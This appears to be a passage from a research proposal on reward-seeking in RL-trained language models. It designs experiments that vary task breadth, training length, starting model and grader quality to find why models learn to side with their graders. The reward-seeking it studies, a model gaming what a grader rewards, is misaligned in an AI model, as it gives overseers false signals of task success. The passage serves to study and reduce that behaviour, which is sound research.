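Between 2024 and 2026, labs trained models on more kinds of tasks, ran RL for longer and started from more capable models. Each change could increase reward-seeking on its own. Longer training gives RL more time to reinforce strategies that earn reward, and a more capable model is better at working out that it is being graded and what the grader rewards. Comparing o1 with a late-2026 model would not separate the effects of the three changes, and comparing checkpoints within one run still does not separate the effect of longer training from that of greater ability.

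The proposed test of generalization, which trains copies of one model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of tasks with equal compute, could also separate these causes. The task sets would need similar starting pass rates, so that models did not learn more from one set than from another. Saving checkpoints during training would show the effect of training length, and repeating the runs with a stronger starting model would help show the effect of ability. A researcher would then apply Højmark and colleagues' test to unfamiliar kinds of work.

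| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Copies trained on more kinds of tasks side with the grader more, even at equal length and ability |
| Length | Siding with the grader increases along every run, including the narrow ones |
| Ability | Models with equal scores on new tasks side with the grader equally, however they trained |

The experiment would have to vary grader quality independently of breadth. Half of the runs could use carefully checked graders, and the other half could use graders with a known fault in 5% of tasks. If breadth increased reward-seeking only in the runs with faulty graders, a lab could fix the problem with better graders and keep adding new kinds of work. With three levels of breadth, two levels of grader quality, two starting models and three repetitions, the experiment would take 36 training runs.

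The number of kinds of tasks could still mislead, because it leaves out how the tasks are graded. If one language model graded all 500 kinds, learning what that grader rewarded would help on every task. If each kind had a different grader, the model being trained would have to work out what each one rewarded, or just do the task. The researcher would therefore need to vary the graders separately from the tasks. The starting model also matters. If it almost never reasons about its grader, even the broadest run may have no such reasoning to amplify. The failed replication on Olmo suggests running a small pilot first to find a model and a length of training that produce the effect.
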